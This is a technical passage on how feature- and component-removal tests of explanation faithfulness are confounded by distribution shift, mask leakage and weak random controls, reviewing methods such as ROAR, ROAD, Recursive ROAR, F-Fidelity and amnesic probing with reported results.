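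As Jain and colleagues blacked out more patches, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". In one example, it classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. By the time a quarter of the image was missing, its predictions were mostly unrelated to the original content. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first. The transformer kept its original prediction for much longer, and when the prediction changed, it was usually to a related class.

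The bias made the removal test useless for the ResNet. Jain and colleagues tested four rankings of the patches on each model:

1. LIME scores for the model itself.
2. LIME scores for a copy trained with a different random seed.
3. LIME scores for the other type of model.
4. Random scores.

On the ResNet, removing the top patches changed predictions at about the same rate under all four rankings. On the transformer, predictions changed fastest when patches were removed by the model's own LIME ranking, followed by the other copy's ranking. Removing patches by the ResNet's ranking or the random one had little effect.

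This result also shows that the random control doesn't fully correct for distribution shift, even though the random patches are black too. If blacking out almost any set of patches is enough to change the prediction, a good ranking has no room to do better than a random one, and a failed test provides little evidence against the explanation.

Filling the removed patches with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for every pixel gave results close to those for black. Blur reduced the bias but left some information from the patches in the image. The transformer was less biased than the ResNet even with blacked-out patches, so part of its advantage came from its architecture. Dropping tokens reduced the bias further.

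The filler also affects the explanations, because many methods calculate their scores by replacing parts of the input. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight filler colours. The top-ranked patches for two colours overlapped little more than two random selections would. If an explanation and its test use the same filler, the explanation may therefore score well because it finds the patches where that filler harms the model's prediction most.

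Qiu and colleagues proposed giving less weight to altered images that are unlike the training data. They estimate each image's closeness to the training data on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiply the classifier's output by this score, so a confident prediction on an image that scores 0.2 counts only a fifth as much. The method has the advantage of leaving the classifier unchanged, but it needs a second trained model to estimate closeness.

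### Training a model to tolerate gaps

Another remedy is to train the network on altered inputs as well. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on intact texts by an average of 0.7 points. It raised accuracy on altered texts by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of replacement then made almost no difference.

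Training models with gaps also changed which explanation method scored better. On SNLI, Hase and colleagues compared LIME with Anchors, which searches for a few words that almost always lead to the same prediction. Anchors had the better sufficiency score for ordinary models, 11.93 against 20.00 (lower is better), but LIME did better for models trained with gaps, with 27.08 against 30.96. Many scores were worse for the models trained with gaps, but Hase and colleagues warn against preferring ordinary models for that reason. Ordinary models produce better scores partly because it is easier to find words that push their confidence to an extreme on strange inputs. The researchers add that training with gaps cannot guarantee that the prior and the random seed have no influence.

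*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) extended the idea to any amount of masking. Masked language models such as RoBERTa are trained to predict hidden words, so they can already handle the mask token. But that training usually masks only about 15% of a text, and the models may lose this ability while being trained on a new task. Madsen and colleagues left half of each training batch intact. In the other half, they chose a share between 0% and 100% for each text and masked that share of its tokens at random.

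Madsen and colleagues tested training with masks on 16 classification datasets and found that it did not reduce performance on intact texts. When they masked every token, models with ordinary training did worse than a rule that always picks the most common class, which is a clear sign of distribution shift. Models trained with masks generally matched that rule. The researchers also ran a statistical test that compares a model's internal activations on masked texts with those on a reference set. They mostly found no sign of distribution shift in models trained with masks, but they note that such a test can detect a shift and cannot prove that there is none.

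Using a model prepared in this way, the researchers removed words in ranked order, recalculated the ranking after each step and compared the result with random masking. Most explanation methods beat random masking. The best ones also work by masking words, and one of them searches directly for the order that lowers performance most. Their success is partly a result of the test's design, because a method that measures the effects of masking should be good at predicting them.

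Special training produces a different model, whose explanations may not apply to the original. Madsen and colleagues say developers should therefore deploy the specially trained model, so that the model they test is the one people use. This works for a new classifier but doesn't help anyone who wants to explain a model already in use. Madsen and colleagues call this a significant limitation, but reply that the law increasingly requires developers to think about explanations before deployment anyway. Their method also doesn't carry over directly to language models that generate text one token at a time, which usually have no mask token, although the researchers suggest ways to add one.

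*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) further trains a copy of the model on inputs with random gaps and uses that copy only for testing. The gaps don't depend on any explanation, so their pattern cannot reveal what an explanation selected, as it can in some methods that retrain the model after removal. The same copy is used to test every explanation method. For two methods on a set of small photographs, the whole procedure took 4,026 seconds, compared with 7,378 seconds for retraining a model for each method.

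The test then never removes more of the input than the copy was trained to handle, which is 10% by default. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels and an explanation selects 400 of them. Removing all 400 would far exceed that limit, so F-Fidelity removes 100 of them at random, records whether the prediction is still correct, and averages over 50 such draws. It also removes random samples of the pixels that the explanation did not select. If the explanation is good, accuracy should drop a lot when selected pixels are removed and only a little when the others are.

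Zheng and colleagues measured how accuracy changes when 10% of the input is missing:

| Data and model | Original model: intact, then 10% missing | Tuned copy: intact, then 10% missing |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100), ResNet | 73.23%, 41.81% | 73.10%, 72.97% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100), image transformer | 50.25%, 39.87% | 46.91%, 47.30% |
| Sensor data from boilers, recurrent network | 80.14%, 61.53% | 77.22%, 73.19% |
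| Sentences (SST-2), recurrent network | 82.45%, 79.82% | 82.68%, 79.24% |

To check F-Fidelity, the researchers added increasing amounts of noise to a reasonable explanation, assuming that noisier versions are less faithful. A good test should then rank the versions from least to most noisy. They scored each test's ranking from −1 for the correct order to +1 for the reverse. On CIFAR-100, they used a ResNet and heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a method based on gradients in a late layer. When they removed the highest-ranked pixels, the usual test scored 0.81, so it tended to prefer noisier explanations. F-Fidelity scored −0.60, which is much better but still imperfect. With another explanation method, F-Fidelity scored a perfect −1.00 and the usual test scored −0.68.

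One objection to F-Fidelity is that it tests a copy, which may not work like the original. Zheng and colleagues reply that their ResNet copy is about as accurate as the original on intact images and mostly makes the same predictions. They found that training with larger gaps makes the copy more robust but reduces this agreement, so they recommend 10% as a compromise. They also show that Grad-CAM heatmaps for the two models look alike.

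These replies are only partly convincing. Two models can make the same predictions for different reasons, and Adebayo and colleagues showed with an edge detector that similar heatmaps are weak evidence that they work the same way. The extra training also lowered the image transformer's accuracy on intact images by more than three points, so the copy differs from the original.

Zheng and colleagues consider the extra training less necessary for text, where the usual test already put the noisy explanations in nearly perfect order, but Hase and colleagues found that it had large benefits for text classifiers. The results may differ partly because the accuracy figures for F-Fidelity stop at 10% of the input, while Hase and colleagues removed up to 80%. Zheng and colleagues recommend first measuring a model's accuracy under random masking and using the usual test if accuracy doesn't drop much.

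### Checking whether a verdict survives

No replacement is right for every purpose, so a careful tester runs the ranking and the random control under several replacements and reports all the results. The replacements should differ in kind, because similar ones can mislead in the same way. Jain and colleagues got much the same misleading results with black, average-coloured and randomly coloured patches, so agreement among them would not have shown that the results were reliable. Comparing patches with dropped tokens, or with a copy of the model trained on inputs with gaps, would be more informative. For activations, a tester can compare zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation.

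If removing the top-ranked components does more damage than removing random ones under every replacement, the result is unlikely to be an artefact of one replacement. If the result depends on the replacement, the pattern may show why. Components that matter under zero ablation but little under mean ablation, like component A in the example, probably supply a constant that the rest of the network depends on. Damage that appears under mean ablation but not under optimal ablation suggests spoofing. In either case, the tester should name the replacement when stating the conclusion, for instance that the model needs the component's usual level of activity but not its variation from one input to the next.

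## Retraining the model after removal, and how the mask gives the answer away

To rule out distribution shift as the cause of a drop in accuracy, Hooker and colleagues trained new models on images that already had pixels missing. Their test, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), works as follows:

1. Train a classifier and use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every image, in the training set as well as the test set.
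2. In each image, replace the top-ranked share of the pixels with the average value of each colour channel.
3. Train a new classifier of the same design from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat with other shares, and with pixels ranked at random.

If the explanation is good, the new classifier should do worse than one trained on images with random pixels missing.

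Hooker and colleagues trained ResNet-50 classifiers on three collections of photographs: ImageNet (about 1.28 million training images), Food-101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (birds). They tested 18 ways of scoring pixels and removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image. They trained five networks per condition to even out chance differences between runs.

The random control is a strong argument for retraining. The classifier's accuracy was 76.68% on intact ImageNet images and fell to 0.5% when 90% of the pixels were removed at random, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained much of the information needed for classification, and unfamiliar input caused at least 63 of the 76 points of accuracy that the original classifier lost.

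### Most explanations did worse than random

The table gives the percentage accuracy of networks retrained after removing the 90% of pixels that each method ranked highest. Lower accuracy indicates a better explanation.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact images) | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
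| Gradients | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, using gradients | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad, using gradients | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Like gradients and integrated gradients, it did worse than a random ranking on every dataset once 30% or more of the pixels were removed. All three had seemed to work when Hooker and colleagues tested them without retraining.

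The two successful methods make 15 noisy copies of an image and compute a heatmap for each. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores and averages them, while VarGrad takes their variance. Averaging without squaring, as in the original SmoothGrad, didn't help. When SmoothGrad was used with gradients on Food-101, the retrained model still reached 83.14% accuracy, almost as high as on intact images.

Squaring the scores of a single heatmap makes large negative scores count as much as large positive ones. Squaring alone put the basic methods slightly ahead of random, so it explains only a small part of the success. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels, but they left the reason to future research. Song, Cha and Seo later found that ROAR favours blurry masks (*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, 2023).

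### What retraining fixes

To check ROAR on data with a known answer, Hooker and colleagues generated examples with 16 features, of which only four contain information about the label:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0 \text{, otherwise } 0.$$

The hidden number $z$ determines the label $y$. The vector $a$ is zero except in its first four places, so only the first four features depend on $z$. The noise $\eta$ affects all 16 features through the fixed vector $d$, and is typically about ten times as large as the signal. The term $\epsilon$ adds a little more noise.

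They fitted a linear model and tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the twelve uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy didn't fall until all twelve were gone and they began removing informative features.

The formula also suggests why the original model did so badly without the uninformative features. In a smaller case with two features, $x_1 = z/10 + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$, the second contains no information about the label. But $x_1 - x_2 = z/10$, so a linear model can subtract the second feature from the first to cancel the noise and get every label right. If a researcher replaces $x_2$ with its average of zero, the model is left with $z/10 + \eta$ and is right only about 53% of the time. A linear model fitted to the 16 features uses the twelve uninformative ones in the same way.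 A retrained model doesn't need them because it can cancel the noise by comparing the four informative features with one another.

ROAR therefore correctly identified which features contain information about the label. But the original model did depend on the other twelve, so the drop without retraining was a real effect of removing them.

### Information in the data and information the model uses

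The main objection to ROAR is that it measures what a new model can learn from the data, while an explanation is supposed to describe the original model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two models differ, but reply that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the original model did not use those inputs or the same information was available elsewhere in the image.

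The first part of this reply assumes that the original model had learned to use the information. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* that training doesn't guarantee this. A model may overlook useful features, or ignore some because others already provide the same information.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found a classifier that used a source tag to recognize horses. A faithful explanation would rank the tag first. But removing the tags leaves the horses in place, so a new classifier can learn to recognize them and its accuracy may barely fall. An unfaithful explanation that marked the horse could get a better ROAR score, because removing the horse would remove more information about the label.

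Song and colleagues proved that this can happen even when an explanation contains no information about the model. In their example, each input consists of two random bits and the label equals the first. If an explanation correctly reports that a model uses the second bit, ROAR removes that bit, and a retrained model can still predict every label from the first. An explanation that always names the first bit, whatever the model does, gets the best possible score.

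Researchers still use ROAR to rank new explanation methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) introduces a method that lowered retrained accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 30% when half the pixels were removed, a larger drop than any competing method produced. The paper presents this as proof that the method finds the features essential to the model's decision. The result is good evidence that the removed pixels contain information about the class, but only indirect evidence that the original model used them.

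Redundancy causes the opposite error, where a faithful explanation fails the test. Suppose two features are exact copies and the model uses only one. A faithful explanation ranks that one first, but after its removal a new model can learn from the copy and be just as accurate. Hooker and colleagues expected to detect such cases by removing larger and larger shares of the features, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy is gone. This can reveal redundancy, but not whether the ranking correctly identified the copy the original model used. For models that ignore some of their inputs entirely, Hooker and colleagues recommend recomputing the ranking after each round of retraining.

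### How the shape of the hole reveals the class

If removing pixels from a photograph leaves a horse-shaped hole, the hole is still good evidence that the photograph showed a horse. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that retrained networks can use such clues, because the explanation determines which pixels are missing and the pattern may differ from class to class.

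Their argument uses mutual information. $I(A;B)$ is the amount by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$, and $I(A;B \mid D)$ is the same amount for someone who already knows $D$. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask (the map of which pixels are missing) and $x'$ the altered image. One can count the information that $x'$ and $M$ together give about the class by starting with either of them:

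$$I(C;x') + I(C;M \mid x') = I(C;M) + I(C;x' \mid M).$$

Moving one term to the other side gives

$$I(C;x') = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

The left side is the class information in the altered image, which limits how accurate a retrained network can be. On the right, $I(C;x' \mid M)$ is the class information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is meant to measure. $I(C;M)$ is the class information in the shape of the mask. The last term, $I(C;M \mid x')$, is the class information the mask would add for someone who has already seen the altered image. If every missing pixel has the same fixed colour, a network can recover the mask from the image, so this term is close to zero and the left side includes nearly all the information in the mask's shape.

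Rong and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A sensible explanation marks the object. Suppose both sides are equally common and the background is the same everywhere. After removal, the remaining pixel values contain no information about the class, but the position of the hole contains one bit, enough to decide between two equally likely classes:

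$$I(C;x') = 0 + 1 - 0 = 1.$$

A retrained network can therefore get every answer right, so the removed parts seem unimportant. If the filling were invisible, the altered image would show only background and the last term would be 1, so the total would be 0 and the network could only guess.

The leak has the opposite effect when researchers remove the least relevant pixels first, because high accuracy then improves the explanation's score. Rong and colleagues imagine an explanation that removes pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. It contains no sensible information about importance but would get the best possible score.

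To measure the leak, they trained a ResNet-18 on masks alone, using eight explanation methods on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. For integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, the network identified the class almost 80% of the time, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images. They also trained a small network to find the missing pixels in altered images, and it made almost no mistakes when those pixels had been filled with a fixed colour.

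Explanation methods that train a second network to select features can create the same problem. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) described how such a network can encode the prediction in its choice of features, and proposed a check called EVAL-X, which uses a separate evaluator trained to work with any subset of the input. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) evaded this check by selecting words in film reviews by how strongly they were associated with the predicted label, using nothing else from the model. EVAL-X failed to detect these encoded explanations at any length from 10 to 100 tokens.

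### Pixels with negative scores

Cai and colleagues found that information about the class can also survive in pixels with negative scores. Many methods give a pixel a negative score when it is evidence for a different class, and removing the highest-scoring pixels first leaves these pixels in place.

Suppose a curved stroke appears in 30 of 100 images of class A and in 70 of 100 images of class B. An intact image with the stroke then has a 70% chance of belonging to class B. An explanation may give the stroke a negative score in the images of class A and a positive score in those of class B. ROAR would then remove it only from the images of class B, so any image that still had the stroke would belong to class A.

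Cai and colleagues used integrated gradients to rank the pixels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Retrained networks reached 98.99% accuracy with only the top-ranked tenth of the pixels, 97.02% with only the bottom-ranked tenth, and 78.62% with a random tenth. The result for the bottom tenth counts as a failure under ROAR, although integrated gradients had separated the informative pixels from the rest by putting them at both ends of the ranking.

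One remedy is to rank pixels by the absolute value of their scores. Another is to keep the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them. Hooker and colleagues had tried this and found that it hardly distinguished between explanation methods. Cai and colleagues think this result was misleading because the comparison mixed methods with and without negative scores.

They also suggest retraining only the last layer of the original network, which stays closer to the model that the explanation describes. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time, this was about 100 times faster than full retraining. On MNIST, when they removed 90% of the pixels by size of score, accuracy fell to 11.35%, close to guessing among ten digits, compared with 32.87% when they removed pixels at random. Even with the new tests, integrated gradients was still almost indistinguishable from random on ImageNet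 with a Swin transformer.

Keeping the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them doesn't solve the problem that Rong and colleagues identified either. The explanation still determines the shape of the remaining region, and a shape that reveals the class can raise the explanation's score.

Zheng and colleagues included ROAR in their check with noisy explanations, in which a score of −1 means the correct order and +1 means the reverse. With the Grad-CAM heatmaps on CIFAR-100, ROAR scored 0.99 when it removed the most relevant pixels first, even worse than the usual test without retraining. They attribute this to the leaking masks and possibly to problems with the training itself. When ROAR removed the least relevant pixels first, the order was perfect. But a leak can raise accuracy in this case too, so this result doesn't show that the masks had stopped leaking.

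### Filling the holes so that they are hard to see

Rong and colleagues tried to stop the leak by making the missing pixels hard to find. In their method, noisy linear imputation, each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones a weight of 1/12 each:

$$x_{i,j} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{direct}} x + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{\text{diagonal}} x.$$

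If some of the neighbours are missing too, the method sets up one such equation for each missing pixel and solves them together. It then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, because otherwise a network could learn to recognize pixels that are exact averages of their neighbours. The small network trained to find missing pixels makes many more mistakes with this filling than with a fixed colour.

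The researchers also tried a generative model. The regions it filled in were even harder to detect, but it required extra training and sometimes added false details, such as new patterns on a dog's body.

They then ranked the eight explanation methods under different versions of the test and measured the rank correlation between the results. For Food-101, they used the same eight methods on a larger network.

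| Versions compared | CIFAR-10: fixed colour | CIFAR-10: noisy linear | Food-101: fixed colour | Food-101: noisy linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most and least relevant first, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Most and least relevant first, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

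With the new filling, the rankings were similar with and without retraining on both datasets. Rong and colleagues concluded that researchers can skip the retraining, and called the resulting test ROAD ("remove and debias"). For one explanation method on CIFAR-10, ROAD took 33 seconds, about 99% less time than ROAR's 3,903 seconds.

Agreement between the two removal orders improved greatly on CIFAR-10, but on Food-101 it disappeared without retraining, which is the setting ROAD uses. Rong and colleagues note that the explanation methods often had nearly equal scores on Food-101, so small differences could change the ranking. They also doubt that perfect agreement is desirable, since a method may be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones. Agreement is also weak evidence of correctness, because two tests can share a bias. Song and colleagues found that ROAD, like ROAR, favours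 blurry masks.

The filling also restores some of the information the test is supposed to remove. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between neighbouring pixels is 0.89, so an average of the neighbours is often close to the original value. When an explanation selects isolated pixels, ROAD may remove very little information, however important those pixels were to the model.

### Recomputing the ranking after each removal

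Texts often contain several words that point to the same answer. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a film review: "The movie is great. I really liked it." An explanation may correctly rank "great" first. After ROAR hides that word, a retrained model can still recognize a positive review from "liked", so the explanation appears to have failed.

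Their solution, Recursive ROAR, is to compute a new ranking after each round:

1. Train a model and rank the words of every text.
2. Replace the top 10% with a mask token.
3. Train a new model on the altered texts.
4. Use the new model to rank the remaining words, and hide another 10%.
5. Continue until every word is hidden, and compare the accuracies with those for random masking.

In the film review, the second model has to rely on "liked", so a faithful explanation should now rank that word highly and the next round should remove it.

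Madsen and colleagues first tried this on the 16-feature dataset from the original ROAR paper. They ranked the features by the weights of a linear model, whereas Hooker and colleagues had used fixed rankings. Recursive ROAR produced exactly the same curve as the correct ranking, while ordinary ROAR did worse.

They then compared four explanation methods on eight text datasets, using RoBERTa and an LSTM with attention, an older type of network. One task was to detect diabetes from hospital records, which averaged about 2,200 tokens and often repeated the same information. On this task, gradients did no better than random under ordinary ROAR but clearly better than random under Recursive ROAR, for both types of model.

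No explanation method was best in every case. Madsen and colleagues scored each one by the area between its curve and the random curve, as a percentage of the largest possible area. On SNLI's sentence pairs, integrated gradients scored 56.7% for RoBERTa but −13.9% for the LSTM, where it did worse than random.

Information about the class can leak in text as well. The explanations in these tests describe the evidence for the correct label, so they may rank "bad" highly in negative reviews but not in positive ones, where it might appear in a phrase such as "not bad". Once the test has hidden the word in all the negative reviews, any review that still contains it must be positive. In one experiment with RoBERTa, accuracy rose slightly when 60% of the words were hidden.

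Recursive ROAR can reduce this leak. The next model may learn the new clue, and a faithful explanation would then rank that clue highly, so the test would remove it. Madsen and colleagues caution that this isn't guaranteed. They argue that the leak in their test can make an explanation look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

The new rankings also take the test further from the original model, because only the first ranking describes that model. Each later one describes a model trained on texts with more words missing. Madsen and colleagues accept that their test measures how well an explanation method works for a type of model on a given task, and that it doesn't establish whether the method is faithful for one particular trained model.

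The compute needed for retraining limits both versions. Every point on the curve requires a newly trained model and, in the recursive version, a new explanation for every text. Madsen and colleagues thought in 2021 that this would be difficult for large language models. Sarpong and Commey still consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests because it controls for distribution shift, but note that researchers have used it only at small scale.

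## Choosing the random control and the other comparisons a valid test needs

Removing almost anything from a neural network makes it somewhat worse. The random control measures this generic damage, and only damage beyond it is evidence for the ranking. But the top-ranked components may differ from random ones in ways that have little to do with the task. For example, they may sit in a layer that the whole network depends on, or form one solid patch of an image while the random pixels are scattered. A careful test therefore needs controls that share these properties, and enough random draws to show how much the result varies by chance.

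### How much of the damage is generic

In amnesic probing, generic damage sometimes accounted for nearly the whole drop. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, wanted to know whether BERT uses grammatical information when it predicts words. A simple classifier can read parts of speech from BERT's activations, but this doesn't show that BERT itself uses them. The researchers therefore removed the information:

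1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as the part of speech, from BERT's last layer of activations.
2. Delete the directions in the activations that the classifier relies on.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Let BERT predict words from the altered activations.
5. Delete an equal number of random directions from the original activations and compare.

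BERT's accuracy on intact activations was about 94%, because in this version of the test it could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Directions removed | Accuracy after targeted removal | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation between words | 738 | 7.05% | 12.31% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 585 | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 61.92% | 89.65% |
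| Names of people, places and so on | 133 | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.21% | 93.75% |

Without the random control, grammatical relations would seem to be the most important property, because removing them lowered accuracy by 87 points. But removing random directions lowered it by 82, so only 5 points can be attributed to the loss of grammatical information itself. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and removing any 738 directions leaves little information of any kind. For coarse parts of speech, random removal lowered accuracy by about 4 points and targeted removal by 32, which is much better evidence that BERT uses the property.

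*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. The new run had to remove more directions for the first two, and this time random removal lowered accuracy more than targeted removal did. For fine-grained parts of speech, accuracy was 4.86% after random removal and 14.6% after targeted removal. Under Elazar and colleagues' rule, this result is no evidence that BERT uses the property.

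The removal method was at fault. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also tried mean projection, which finds only one direction per label by comparing the average activation for that label with the average for all others. Deleting the 45 directions it found lowered accuracy to 65.39%, while deleting 45 random ones left it at 93.85%. A random control can therefore fail because the removal method is too crude to reveal a real effect.

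Even a successful random control doesn't show that only the intended information was removed. The deleted directions may also carry something that correlates with grammar, such as a word's position in the sentence. Elazar and colleagues checked this by giving BERT the correct labels back and retraining its final layer. For coarse parts of speech, accuracy recovered completely, to 97.26%, although a few percentage points of that came from the extra training. For grammatical relations, it reached only 73.78%, so other information had been removed too.

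The amount of generic damage also depends on the data. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained text classifiers on one collection of reviews and tested explanations on others. For a model trained on Yelp reviews, they ranked words with DeepLift, which compares activations with those for a blank input. DeepLift's normalised comprehensiveness was 0.16 on Yelp but 0.21 and 0.23 on two collections of film reviews. Random rankings also rose, from 0.12 to 0.17 and 0.19. DeepLift's lead was therefore 0.04 on all three collections, so its higher scores don't show that its explanations were more faithful on unfamiliar text.

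Some explanation methods scored worse than random rankings. When Chrysostomou and Aletras tested a model trained on reviews of musical instruments on reviews of groceries, random rankings scored 0.27, DeepLift 0.25 and attention weights 0.22. They recommend using an explanation method on unfamiliar data only if it beats a random ranking there.

### Matching number and layer

Amnesic Probing shows why the random control must remove as many components as the test does. Deleting 264 random directions lowered BERT's accuracy by about 4 points, and deleting 738 lowered it by 82.

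Removing the same number of layers in the random control is not enough if some layers matter far more than others. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed six random layers at a time from a small Qwen model and measured its perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse. One draw included the first layer and gave a perplexity of 204,370, while draws without that layer averaged 350. An average over all the draws would be far from the result of any single draw.

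A layer-matched control avoids such accidents. It contains the same number of components from each layer as the selected set, but none of the selected components. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) applied this control to attention heads in three language models with about a billion active parameters each. In Pythia 1B, removing five heads selected for a task about comparing years lowered accuracy by 69 points. Removing five other heads from the same layers had no effect in any of ten draws.

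The control worked less well on another task, continuing sequences such as the days of the week. In OLMo 1B, removing the selected heads lowered accuracy by 81 points, but removing other heads from the same layers lowered it by 57.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1. The selected heads were in the first layer, which prepares the input for every later layer. Xu considers the layer-matched control weak there, because removing almost any head does damage and the amount varies greatly between draws. The selected heads may still be important, but this comparison can't single them out.

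If two sets of heads are not matched by layer, a difference between the effects of removing them may come from their depth. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, sorted the attention heads of a Gemma 4 model into two kinds. Content-sensitive heads respond to details that should make no difference, such as whether a painting or a mountain is north of someone. Abstraction-sensitive heads respond to changes in the relation, such as from north to south. The researchers zeroed the top $k$ heads of each kind, for every $k$ up to half of all heads, and measured how closely the model's answers still matched people's. They also removed $k$ random heads, with five draws for each $k$.

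Removing content-sensitive heads reduced the match between the model's answers and people's more than removing random heads did, while removing abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the content-sensitive heads make the model's answers human-like. They sensibly drew new random sets at every $k$, since the damage from removing any heads changes with the number removed. But they did not match the random sets by layer, and content-sensitive heads tend to sit in earlier layers than abstraction-sensitive ones, so depth may explain part of the difference.

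The random draws also become unreliable when $k$ is large, because they must avoid both top-$k$ sets, which together contain $2k$ heads. Once $k$ exceeds a third of all heads, fewer than $k$ remain to draw from, so the procedure can't work as described. Just below that point, the five draws contain mostly the same heads, so they understate how much random sets vary.

### Matching activation size and frequency

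Removing a component with large activations may do more damage than removing others simply because it changes more. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) removed Gemma-2-2B features that respond to a single token. It paired each one with five random features with activations about as large, and removed these at the same positions in the text.

The single-token features did more damage. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the single-token feature always does more damage), the result was between 0.56 and 0.70, depending on the type of sparse autoencoder. It was 0.27 to 0.43 among the quarter of features with the smallest activations and 0.69 to 0.83 among the quarter with the largest, so activation size affects the strength of the effect but can't fully explain it.

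Frequency also matters, because a feature that is active on many tokens has more opportunities to affect the model's average performance. If exact matches are hard to find, researchers can weight the features to even out the difference in frequency. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) weighted features this way to compare dictionaries of different sizes. The paper did not test removal, but the same correction would work in a removal test.

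Researchers can also match controls on several properties at once. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined why a small language model temporarily does worse than chance during training. It measured six properties of each selected attention head, put them on a common scale and looked for the most similar heads in the same layer. It built 200 control sets this way. Removing the selected heads had an effect of +1.092, while removing the control sets had effects ranging from −0.023 to +0.056. In a second, separately trained model, the selected heads were still unusual, but their effect did not clearly exceed that of the strongest control sets.

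Matching the control too closely to the top-ranked features can hide a real effect. If a feature matters because it is often active, removing equally active control features may do just as much damage, and the test will then show no difference. The right properties to match are the ones a sceptic would offer as an alternative explanation for the damage.

### Scattered pixels, solid blocks and rankings that ignore the model

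For images, the usual random control removes scattered pixels. Song and colleagues compared this with removing one random rectangle of the same total area, which also uses no information about the image or the model. They used CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, and retrained the classifier after each removal, as in ROAR.

| Share of the image removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one block |
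|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7556 | 0.6586 |
| 30% | 0.7269 | 0.4384 |
| 50% | 0.7099 | 0.2815 |
| 70% | 0.6772 | 0.1705 |
| 90% | 0.6195 | 0.0533 |

Removing a block covering a tenth of the image did more damage than removing scattered pixels covering 70%. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can make up for scattered gaps, but a block may hide a bird's whole head. Removing the connected regions that an explanation marks can therefore do more damage than removing scattered pixels simply because of their shape. A fairer control would remove regions of the same shape, for instance by using the mask that the same explanation method produced for a different image, which would also preserve any tendency to mark the centre of the picture.

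Song and colleagues then tested whether they could improve an explanation's score by smoothing its heatmap. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it can't add information about the model, and it may destroy some. They blurred nine kinds of heatmap on three datasets and removed three different shares of the pixels, which gave 81 comparisons. Blurring improved the average score in 76 of them under ROAR and in 78 under ROAD. Replacing each pixel's score with the highest score nearby, which also makes masks more connected, improved the average in 74 under ROAR and 76 under ROAD.

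Some of these improvements were small, and the 81 comparisons are not independent. But the roughness of the masks also predicted the scores of unblurred heatmaps, accounting for 82% to 95% of the variation in retrained accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share removed. Song and colleagues recommend reporting roughness alongside the score.

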